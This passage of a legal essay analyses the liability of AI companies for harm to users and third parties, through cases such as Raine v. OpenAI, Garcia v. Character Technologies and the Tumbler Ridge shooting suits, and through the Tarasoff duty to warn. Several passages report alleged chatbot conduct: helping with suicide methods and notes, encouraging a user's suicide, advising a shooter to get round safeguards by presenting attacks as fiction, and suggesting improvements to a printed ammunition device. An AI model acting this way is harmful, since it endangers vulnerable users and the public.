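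Johns-Manville argued that compensation on such a scale was punishment enough. The court answered that a company can budget for compensation and sell the product anyway. Suppose a manufacturer expects 1,000 claims like the Fischers' and would lose $200 million in profit if it printed an honest label. Compensation would cost it $91 million, so it would be $109 million better off not warning users. With punitive damages of $300,000 in each case, it would owe $391 million and be $191 million worse off. These figures assume that every victim sues. If many never connect their illness with the product, the company would owe less, making it more profitable not to warn users.

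Making a company pay punitive damages repeatedly for the same concealment can use up the money needed to compensate later victims. By 1986 people had filed more than 30,000 asbestos suits, over 11,000 of them naming Johns-Manville, which had gone into bankruptcy in 1982. From 1991 federal judge Charles Weiner separated punitive damages claims from the asbestos cases he managed and let the compensation claims go ahead. Behrens and Silverman (2011) defend this policy in *Punitive Damages in Asbestos Personal Injury Litigation* as a way to protect compensation for the sick.

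Johns-Manville also fought to keep the letters away from juries, since they could help a claimant only if the court admitted them as evidence. The Fifth Circuit's *Hansen v. Johns-Manville Products Corporation* mentions an earlier ruling that a trial judge was wrong to admit three of them.

The tobacco industry had a defence that asbestos makers lacked, because federal law has required a warning on American cigarette packets since 1966. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that federal law barred smokers from arguing that advertisements after 1969 should have included stronger warnings. But smokers could still sue for fraud if the companies had lied about the dangers, even though the packets carried the required warning.

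### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI characters, and he became attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Quimbee's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* recounts that his therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media for his problems. In February 2024 he died by suicide moments after talking with the character.

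His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that they had released the app to the public, including teenagers, despite known dangers, and that its designers had made the characters seem like real people. The defendants replied that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment protects, and that the app was a service, not a product.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

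In ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so this ruling didn't establish what the company knew or whether a warning would have saved Setzer. No jury will decide those questions in this case, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

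Setzer's parents had already taken his phone away, though he later found it. They and the therapist were looking for the cause of his decline in the wrong place. A warning to parents that some teenagers became dangerously attached to the characters could have directed them to the app, even if a similar warning to Setzer himself would have done nothing.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, they allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods and offered to help with a suicide note. When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly replied that this didn't mean he owed them survival.

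The parents offer unusually specific evidence of what OpenAI knew. They allege that its own monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. They also allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it before a competitor's model. If the first allegation is true, OpenAI had a warning about one identifiable user, which the asbestos makers never had about Borel. But how much the flags count as a warning depends on whether a person read them and how many other users set them off.

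OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to TechSpot, its answer to the complaint attributed the death to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI pointed out that its terms of service forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively, and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. According to Carrier Management (2025), Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

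After the parents sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose teenager might be in distress. US courts usually don't let claimants use later improvements to prove that a company was careless, since allowing this would discourage companies from improving their products. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's highest court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines may therefore be able to use the new controls to show that a safer design was feasible.

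By September 2026 OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users or people around them (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). A California court in San Francisco is handling many of them together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the claimants, expected three new suits to join them in October. In one, the family of 15-year-old Mathias Habib alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering. There was still no sign of a verdict against OpenAI in Raine or the coordinated cases.

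### The suits by state attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main charge is that OpenAI deceived people, particularly parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The states cite examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence.

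The states rely partly on whistleblowers and other insiders who had indicated that OpenAI should have been aware of the dangers. The states allege that the company nevertheless kept issuing new releases without enough safety testing. They also cite its unfulfilled promise to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

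The states avoid the hardest step of a failure-to-warn claim, which is showing that a better warning would have saved a particular child. Under most consumer-protection laws, an attorney general can seek penalties and court orders by proving that a company misled the public. The states still have to identify false or misleading claims. A statement that the app is suitable for 12-year-olds is much easier to test than a vague promise to take safety seriously. The suits were only weeks old in early December 2026, and none of the nine states had obtained a judgment.

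### The companies' main defences

AI companies argue that product liability law doesn't apply to software because it developed around physical goods such as tyres and vaccines. Ayanian notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. One case he cites is a 1984 California dispute over sales tax on programs delivered on punch cards, but a tax case is weak authority on liability for injuries caused by a chatbot. The *Restatement* treats intangible things as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical ones. A subscription that millions of people buy in identical form seems to meet that test. If a court disagrees, the claimant can still sue in negligence, which also applies to services.

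The argument about protected speech is stronger. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Character Technologies told Judge Conway that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media companies, including some over suicides. It also argued that its users have a right to hear what the chatbots say. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises Conway for "only a cursory analysis" of the issue.

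Conway's distinction between defects and ideas works well for some complaints, such as a missing age check or parental alert, which is a fault in the app whatever the chatbot talks about. It works badly when the alleged defect is that the chatbot encourages despair, because the only fix is to change what it tells people. A duty to warn interferes less with speech than a duty to redesign, since the company can leave the output alone and add a notice. Courts would still have to decide how far they can compel a company to publish that notice.

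Misuse, OpenAI's main defence in *Raine*, has a narrower meaning in law than in a company's terms of service. The court in *Borel* defined misuse as use that the manufacturer could not reasonably foresee, and refused to apply the term to an insulator who didn't wear a respirator. A rule against asking ChatGPT about suicide is evidence that OpenAI expected people to ask. OpenAI's better argument is that Adam broke another rule by getting round safeguards that would otherwise have protected him. This argument depends on how hard the safeguards were to get round. If a teenager could do so by saying he was writing a story, OpenAI should have expected it to happen.

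A company may also argue that it warned the user. In its terms, OpenAI tells people not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth, and Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. These notices resemble the early asbestos labels because they mention a minor risk, that the chatbot may be wrong, but leave out the serious one, that a vulnerable person may become dependent on it or come to harm. A child's parents are also unlikely to see a notice in the terms of service. Telling a user more than 100 times to seek help is a much better warning, because it is specific and arrives at the right moment. But if the same chatbot was also encouraging him, as the Raines allege, a jury could decide that the encouragement defeated the warnings.

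Both sides will also argue about causation. Judges traditionally treated suicide as a free choice for which nobody else was liable, although they have made exceptions. Ayanian explains that the usual test in California is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. OpenAI says its response includes "difficult facts" about Adam's mental health, presumably to show that other causes mattered more. But evidence that a user was already vulnerable can also hurt the company if it knew that vulnerable people were using its product.

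### The European Union's new directive

The EU has legislated that software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985, covers stand-alone software, software that people use online, and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). It exempts developers who supply free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law.

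An injured person has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. In deciding this, judges can consider its instructions and warnings, its foreseeable uses, and how it may change as it learns. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for chatbot cases.

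Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product. The new directive removes that defence for defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a company releases a safe chatbot in 2027, and an update in 2028 causes it to flatter delusional users. The company can't defend itself by showing that the first version was safe. It would also be liable if it failed to release an update needed to keep the chatbot safe.

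A developer can still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may limit this defence. If the product stays under the developer's control, knowledge gained during that time also counts. The developer of an online chatbot therefore can't rely for long on what was unknown at launch.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents if the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

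But the directive provides only for compensation. Under it, a developer that hid a fault for years would owe an injured user the same amount as one that never noticed the fault. New Jersey's judges used punitive damages to avoid this result.

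## A company's duty to warn people whom a user threatens

The victim of an attack by a ChatGPT user may never have used ChatGPT, so the company's duty to warn users doesn't help the victim's family in court. The family must show that the company owed a duty to a stranger, but the common law doesn't normally require anyone to rescue strangers. Their closest precedent is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California decision about a psychiatric patient. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting are the most prominent test so far of whether AI companies have a similar duty.

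### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to one family's complaint, quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the reason was "gun violence activity and planning". Staff reviewed the conversations and debated whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company later said the chats did not meet its threshold for a report, which *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) describes as evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others.

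Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know about that account until after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about her use of ChatGPT only after the attack, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*.

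In April a local newspaper printed a letter in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not gone to the police. The apology isn't an admission of liability, since people can regret not doing something the law never required. A British Columbia court couldn't treat the letter as evidence of fault, because a provincial statute excludes apologies. US courts give apologies less protection.

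OpenAI accepts that it found the account alarming enough to ban and that it didn't call the police. The parties disagree about how dangerous the chats looked in June 2025, who made the decision, how much ChatGPT helped the user, and whether the law required OpenAI to call the police.

### What the plaintiffs allege

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded, first sued OpenAI in British Columbia. She alleged that the company "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning of a ...", according to CBC News' *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*. In April the families of seven victims, including Gebala's, sued OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooting. Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims,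 according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators decided in June 2025 that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. The September plaintiffs also allege that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. They make the allegation about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", which means they believe it but can't yet prove it.

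British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It too alleges that company leaders rejected a recommendation to call the police, and that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

If the investigators did recommend a report, the plaintiffs have a good answer to the objection that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because trained people judged the threat credible eight months before anyone was hurt. OpenAI's liability depends less on which executive overruled them, since a company is generally responsible for its employees' decisions.

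The chatbot's own conduct is also disputed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two *Mother Jones* articles, which reported that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested how to make it work better. If a court finds that this happened and contributed to the attack, it will be much harder to see OpenAI as a bystander that only knew of a plan.

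### What OpenAI answers

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not say whether the investigators had recommended a report.

OpenAI's threshold doesn't settle what reasonable care required. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. The owners were liable even though most others didn't supply radios either. An AI company can likewise be careless even if it follows its own policy or its industry's.

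This threshold is weak because it requires the risk to be "immediate". Someone who prepares an attack for months may pose no immediate risk until the last few days, and by then a banned user may be talking to another chatbot, or to the same one under a new account. Immediacy is a sensible test for sending armed officers to a house tonight, but it is too strict for asking local police to find out whether a teenager who keeps describing gun violence has access to guns.

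OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the user's conversations with ChatGPT selectively. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company says ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she get professional help. OpenAI also says that she complained about newer versions of ChatGPT after a series of safe responses, and that her use then fell by more than 90%.

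These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT was a willing accomplice. But every refusal was also a sign that something was wrong, and a user with 1,800 refusals should stand out. If many of them came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody at OpenAI looked at that account.

In September, OpenAI also asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge turn away a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. The company said the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools", according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI might also use that list to contest causation, by arguing that other institutions could have stopped her. Niki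 Sharma, the province's attorney general, replies that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report her.

The choice of court could affect how much OpenAI pays. British Columbia's wrongful death law mostly compensates families for financial losses, which are small when the victim is a child, and Canadian courts cap awards for pain and suffering. A California judge who kept the cases might still apply Canadian law to some questions.

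OpenAI's broadest argument is that it had no legal duty to tell the police. In a separate motion to dismiss, it denies having the special duty that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. It filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

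OpenAI wanted to keep the chats in the court papers sealed. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and told the plaintiffs to file the papers publicly on 8 December, with narrow redactions for such things as instructions for making weapons. She left the complete chat logs under seal while the parties negotiated over them. The order did not decide either motion to dismiss, and at that point she had not ruled on the forum or the duty to warn.

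OpenAI had cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, but Corley found in the order that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding may matter later, because if the Act had forbidden OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, it would have been hard to blame the company for not doing so. Even where the Act applies, it lets a provider tell US authorities about an emergency involving a danger of death.

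### Tarasoff v. Regents

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he meant to kill a woman, whom the therapist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided that he needed to be confined, and they notified the campus police orally and in writing. Officers questioned him, thought he was rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar later shot and stabbed her to death.

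Tarasoff's parents sued. California's highest court first recognised a duty to warn, then reheard the case and in 1976 replaced that duty with a wider duty to protect. If a therapist determines that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step. The therapists had no relationship with Tarasoff, but the court held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to create the duty. It found that the police had no such relationship with Tarasoff or Poddar and did not owe her a warning.

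Poddar's doctors contacted the police, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have done, but this didn't save Tarasoff. OpenAI can cite the case as evidence that calling the police often achieves nothing. The plaintiffs can reply that officers who knew about the weapons and the planning would have had more reason to act, and that the court in *Tarasoff* wanted more protection for victims.

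Four years later the same court limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a violent young offender into his mother's custody although he had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood. He killed a five-year-old within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the offender had not threatened any identifiable child. It also doubted that a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done much good.

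California's legislature narrowed the duty further in 1985. Under its statute, a therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Courts elsewhere have been more favorable to victims. In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck* (1980), a man who had been receiving psychiatric care from the US government fired a shotgun into a crowded Nebraska nightclub. A federal judge applying Nebraska law held that the therapists needed only to have been reasonably able to foresee a danger to people like the victims, even if they couldn't have identified the victims in advance.

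According to Lior, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 allow them to disclose threats without requiring it, and four have no such duty. Whether a victim's family has a good claim can therefore depend on the state.

OpenAI's duty to warn may depend largely on whether the chats it reviewed in June 2025 named a person or a school. Under *Thompson*, a general wish to shoot people would probably not create that duty. If Van Rootselaar had named her school, a court could treat its pupils and staff as identifiable, because one call to the principal would have reached them all. Under *Lipari*, the plaintiffs might not need to show that the chats named a target.

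If the cases move to Canada, OpenAI may face a different test. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man facing trial had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kidnap and murder sex workers in Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that a threat to an identifiable group could justify breaching confidentiality if the danger was serious and imminent, but whether the psychiatrist had a duty to do so was not at issue.

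### Is an AI company like a therapist?

In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's highest court set out a two-step test for whether a defendant has a duty to protect someone from a third person. Judges first ask whether the defendant had a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, or some other source of a duty. If so, they consider policy reasons for limiting the duty. OpenAI can therefore win at the first step, without proving that reports to the police would do more harm than good.

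A therapist knows a patient by name, meets him regularly and has accepted responsibility for his treatment, whereas OpenAI has a standard contract with each user and may know little about most of them beyond an email address. This is a weak basis for a special relationship, and makes OpenAI more like a phone company than a doctor. But a phone company doesn't listen to calls or decide which customers sound dangerous. OpenAI reviewed Van Rootselaar's chats, assessed whether she sounded dangerous, and had enough control over her access to ban her.

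A court could hold that a special relationship arises when an employee reviews a user's threats. Companies could then avoid the duty to warn by reviewing less, though Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as a defence. A better rule would also cover a company that ignores flags any reasonable service would have checked.

The plaintiffs don't need a special relationship for their claims about ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT helped the shooter prepare, they can argue that OpenAI increased the danger, and ordinary negligence may be enough. They would still have to prove that the answers contributed to the shooting.

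The comparison is weaker on expertise. The duty in *Tarasoff* depends on what a competent professional would have concluded about the patient. Even trained psychotherapists find violence hard to predict, as Lior points out, and content moderators usually have less training and have never met the user. This is a good reason not to hold AI companies liable for every threat they misjudge, but a much weaker excuse if OpenAI's investigators correctly judged this threat credible. Kwon says the team works with mental-health, behavioural and law-enforcement experts, which makes it harder for OpenAI to plead inexperience.

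Lior argues that a duty to warn should be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because therapists owe patients a strict duty of secrecy and chatbot companies don't. A company would therefore face fewer legal obstacles to making a report, but the report could still harm the user as much as a therapist's would. People tell chatbots about affairs, illnesses and violent fantasies because the conversations feel private, whatever the terms of service allow.

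Losing that trust could also lead to deaths. In a 2014 article, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn for therapists raised homicide rates by about 5%. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect their therapist to report them, and therapists may avoid dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because other differences between the states could have affected the result, but it's a reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

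### The Florida State University and Gavalas suits

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her response that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting.

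OpenAI would find it harder to plead ignorance about Van Rootselaar, whose chats its staff had reviewed. Without such a review, a claimant has to show either that the company should have been reviewing the chats or that the chatbot's answers were themselves wrongful, an argument that doesn't depend on *Tarasoff*.

In *Gavalas v. Google*, the person who died was the user. Jonathan Gavalas's father sued in March 2026, alleging that Google's Gemini chatbot carried on a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could "be together". According to the complaint, which Lior summarises, the account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content. Google never restricted the account, although Gavalas had reportedly sent the chatbot pictures of knives and a video of himself crying and saying he loved it.

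Gavalas was Google's user, so his father can rely on product liability and needs *Tarasoff* less than the Tumbler Ridge families do. But as in *Raine*, much depends on whether anyone at the company read the flags.

It is also less obvious whom Google should have told. Poddar's therapists could have called Tarasoff's family, but a company may not know who is close to an adult user. Lior suggests letting users name an emergency contact in advance. This would be less intrusive than calling the police, but it wouldn't work for users who gave a false name or had no one to choose.

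### False alarms among a billion users

A popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, while a therapist may have 50 patients. Suppose a service has a billion users, and 100 of them will try to carry out a serious attack this year. Its software flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.01% of everyone else. That produces 90 true flags and about 100,000 false ones, so about one flagged user in 1,100 is an attacker. If the company sent every flag to the police, nearly everyone they investigated as a result would be harmless.

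Human review changes these figures greatly. Suppose reviewers report 80% of the real attackers they see and 1% of the harmless users. That would be 72 attackers and about 1,000 harmless users, so roughly one report in 15 would be right. If the company also requires clear signs of an imminent attack, it might report only 36 attackers and 50 harmless users.

| Stage | Attackers | Other users | Share who are attackers |
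|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Reported after human review | 72 | 1,000 | About 1 in 15 |
| Reported only if an attack seems imminent | 36 | 50 | About 2 in 5 |

A strict threshold like OpenAI's makes each report much more reliable, but in this example it misses 64 of the 100 attackers. If the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, the looser rule would prevent 36 attacks and the stricter one 18. Preventing the extra 18 would mean reporting another 950 harmless people, or about 53 for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that if the police only made a discreet inquiry, but far fewer would if officers broke down doors.

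The company can't plausibly claim that reading the flags would be too expensive. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 flags take about 25,000 hours, which is a year's work for 14 people. A company with a billion users could afford this even if each flag took an hour.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 0.1% of users, it flags a million harmless people, and the same reviewers would report 10,000 of them. Lior expects many false alarms because violent talk is so common online. Novelists, gamers and people who are furious with a boss may all write things that look like plans.

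Repeated flags are better evidence than one, but by less than a simple calculation suggests. If flags were independent, two on the same account would leave 81 attackers and only 10 harmless users. But they aren't, because the same harmless habit can set off the software repeatedly. Someone writing a crime novel may collect 38 flags in five weeks. So when an account has many flags, the company has strong reason to have a person read it soon, but little reason to call the police before then.

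Users lose privacy before anyone contacts the police, because software has to scan a billion people's conversations and staff have to read private material from 100,000 users who were never going to attack anyone. A report can then leave an innocent person with a police file, or bring armed officers to the home of somebody in a mental-health crisis. Some users also live under governments that imprison people for their opinions. A duty to report threats could give those governments a reason to demand other conversations, or to call a planned protest a threat.

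These drawbacks are a good argument against reporting every flag, but not against reporting a plan that competent reviewers have found credible. Staff had already done much of the harm to Van Rootselaar's privacy by reading her chats. A police inquiry would have harmed her further, but that harm is small compared with the deaths the plaintiffs say the investigators feared.

A company can also act without involving the police. Banning an account achieves little if the user can open another, and it may leave the company knowing less about someone it already considers dangerous. OpenAI could have tried to detect her return by comparing devices or payment details. That would be much less intrusive than requiring every user to show identification, though a determined user could evade detection.

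### Canada's Bill C-34

Legislators could avoid years of argument over *Tarasoff* by writing a duty to report into law. On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on social media and chatbot services. Chatbot operators would have to reduce the risk that their systems communicate harmful content or behave in certain harmful ways.

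Section 51 would require emergency measures for crises, such as referring a user to help. Section 52 would allow regulations to add measures for emergencies. Section 58 would require each operator to submit a digital safety plan that discloses its criteria for notifying the police. As introduced, the bill does not expressly require operators to notify the police.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI would probably have had to disclose its immediate-risk threshold, but it wouldn't expressly have been required to report Van Rootselaar. Disclosure would have let the Commission question the threshold before anyone died, and would now make it easier for the families to check whether OpenAI had followed its own rule. But a company could comply by disclosing a weak rule and following it. Referral to a crisis line might help a desperate user, but would probably do little to stop one determined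 to kill.

The bill also has a provision headed "Proactive search of content not required", which protects privacy but leaves companies some freedom to decide how hard they look for threats. Operators can face financial penalties for breaches, but they can plead due diligence. If the bill passes, the new duties would come into force only on a date set by the cabinet.

The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants more than this and has asked the federal government for national standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns and credible risks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, also criticises leaving the decision to companies. He told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the safety systems.

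A company that can be punished only for failing to report threats will report almost anyone. US banks face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, and they file millions of reports a year. Parliament could limit this by requiring a trained person to review the conversation first, and requiring a report only if that person finds a credible plan to kill or seriously injure people. The law should not require the attack to be imminent, since police need time to investigate. A company that reviewed a case carefully and decided not to report it should have a defence, even if the user later attacked someone.

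## The personal liability of executives and directors

A company is a legal person separate from the people who run it, and it normally pays for the wrongs its employees commit at work. A cyclist injured by a delivery driver can sue the driver and the company, but she can't sue the chief executive merely for being in charge. For the same reason, a court could order OpenAI to compensate every family in Tumbler Ridge without Sam Altman owing them anything.

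Executives and directors are personally liable only for what they did or failed to do themselves. Suppose the head of safety at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, sends a memo to the chief executive and the board. She reports that the new model will help an amateur make a poison gas if he rephrases his request a few times, and she recommends delaying the release by a month to fix this. The chief executive releases the model on schedule and the directors do nothing. A user later kills six people with the gas. The families can sue the company, but they need separate grounds to sue the people who read the memo.

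### Taking part in the wrong

An executive who commits, orders or approves a wrong can owe damages alongside the company. California's leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman put up outdoor lights at her home in a condominium complex. The association's board knew about crime in the complex but ordered her to remove the lights. She switched them off, and an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the directors as well as the association.

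Under the court's test, a claimant must show either that a director authorised, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct, or that he knew or should have known that something dangerous under his control could injure her and carelessly failed to deal with it. In both cases, she must also prove that a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

The claims against Altman need evidence about his own conduct. Bond reports an allegation that he and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, approve decisions about whether to refer safety concerns to the police. If so, Altman had authority over such decisions, but he may never have heard of this one. To prove that he "ratified" it, the plaintiffs must also show that he knew the main facts. An email that described the user's chats and asked for his approval would be strong evidence of this, while a monthly report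 saying that the company had banned 4,000 accounts would be almost no evidence.

British Columbia alleges more directly that Altman and other senior executives rejected the safety team's advice. According to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI's denial, as Bond quotes it, concerns Lehane, who is not a defendant in the September suits, and leaves open whether Altman took part.

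Proving that Altman made the decision wouldn't make him liable if the law allowed OpenAI to keep quiet, so this claim against him depends on the same disputed duty to warn as the claim against the company.

Even if the plaintiffs win, Altman may not pay anything himself, because companies usually cover their executives' legal costs and damages. But proving that he was involved could expose OpenAI to large punitive damages. In California, a company generally owes punitive damages for an employee's misconduct only if an officer, director or other senior manager took part in it or approved it.

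The chief executive who received the memo about poison gas is more exposed to liability. He knew about the specific danger, had control of the model and ordered its release. The directors are harder to sue unless they voted on the release or had reserved that decision for themselves. Reading the memo does not amount to approving the release, but a director who knew the chief executive was about to go ahead and had the power to stop him would have to explain why she didn't.

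### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Criminal law usually requires proof of a guilty mind, but US food and drug law has lesser offences that don't. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for shipments of mislabelled and substandard drugs, without requiring proof that he knew about them. The judges reasoned that Congress had chosen to put the risk on people who share responsibility for the business, because the public can't protect itself.

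John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. The Food and Drug Administration warned him about insanitary conditions at a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970, and about rodents at a Baltimore warehouse in January 1972. Colleagues assured him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with the problem. Inspectors returned in March and found rodents still contaminating the food. A jury convicted Park, and the court fined him $250.

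In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecution had to show that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and that he had failed to do so. Park argued that he was entitled to rely on his subordinates, so the Court allowed the jury to hear about the 1970 warning, which showed that his staff had already failed him once and that he had less reason to rely on them again.

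Corporate Compliance Insights objects that a prosecutor can apparently prove a basic case "off of a business card", and that the Court didn't require proof that the officer caused the violation. But an officer can defend himself by showing that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct it, though this is difficult in practice. The president of a Hawaiian food company tried this defence in *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), after birds got into his warehouse and contaminated the rice. He said he had been waiting for materials to build a wire cage, but the appeal court rejected the defence because he could have built the cage sooner.

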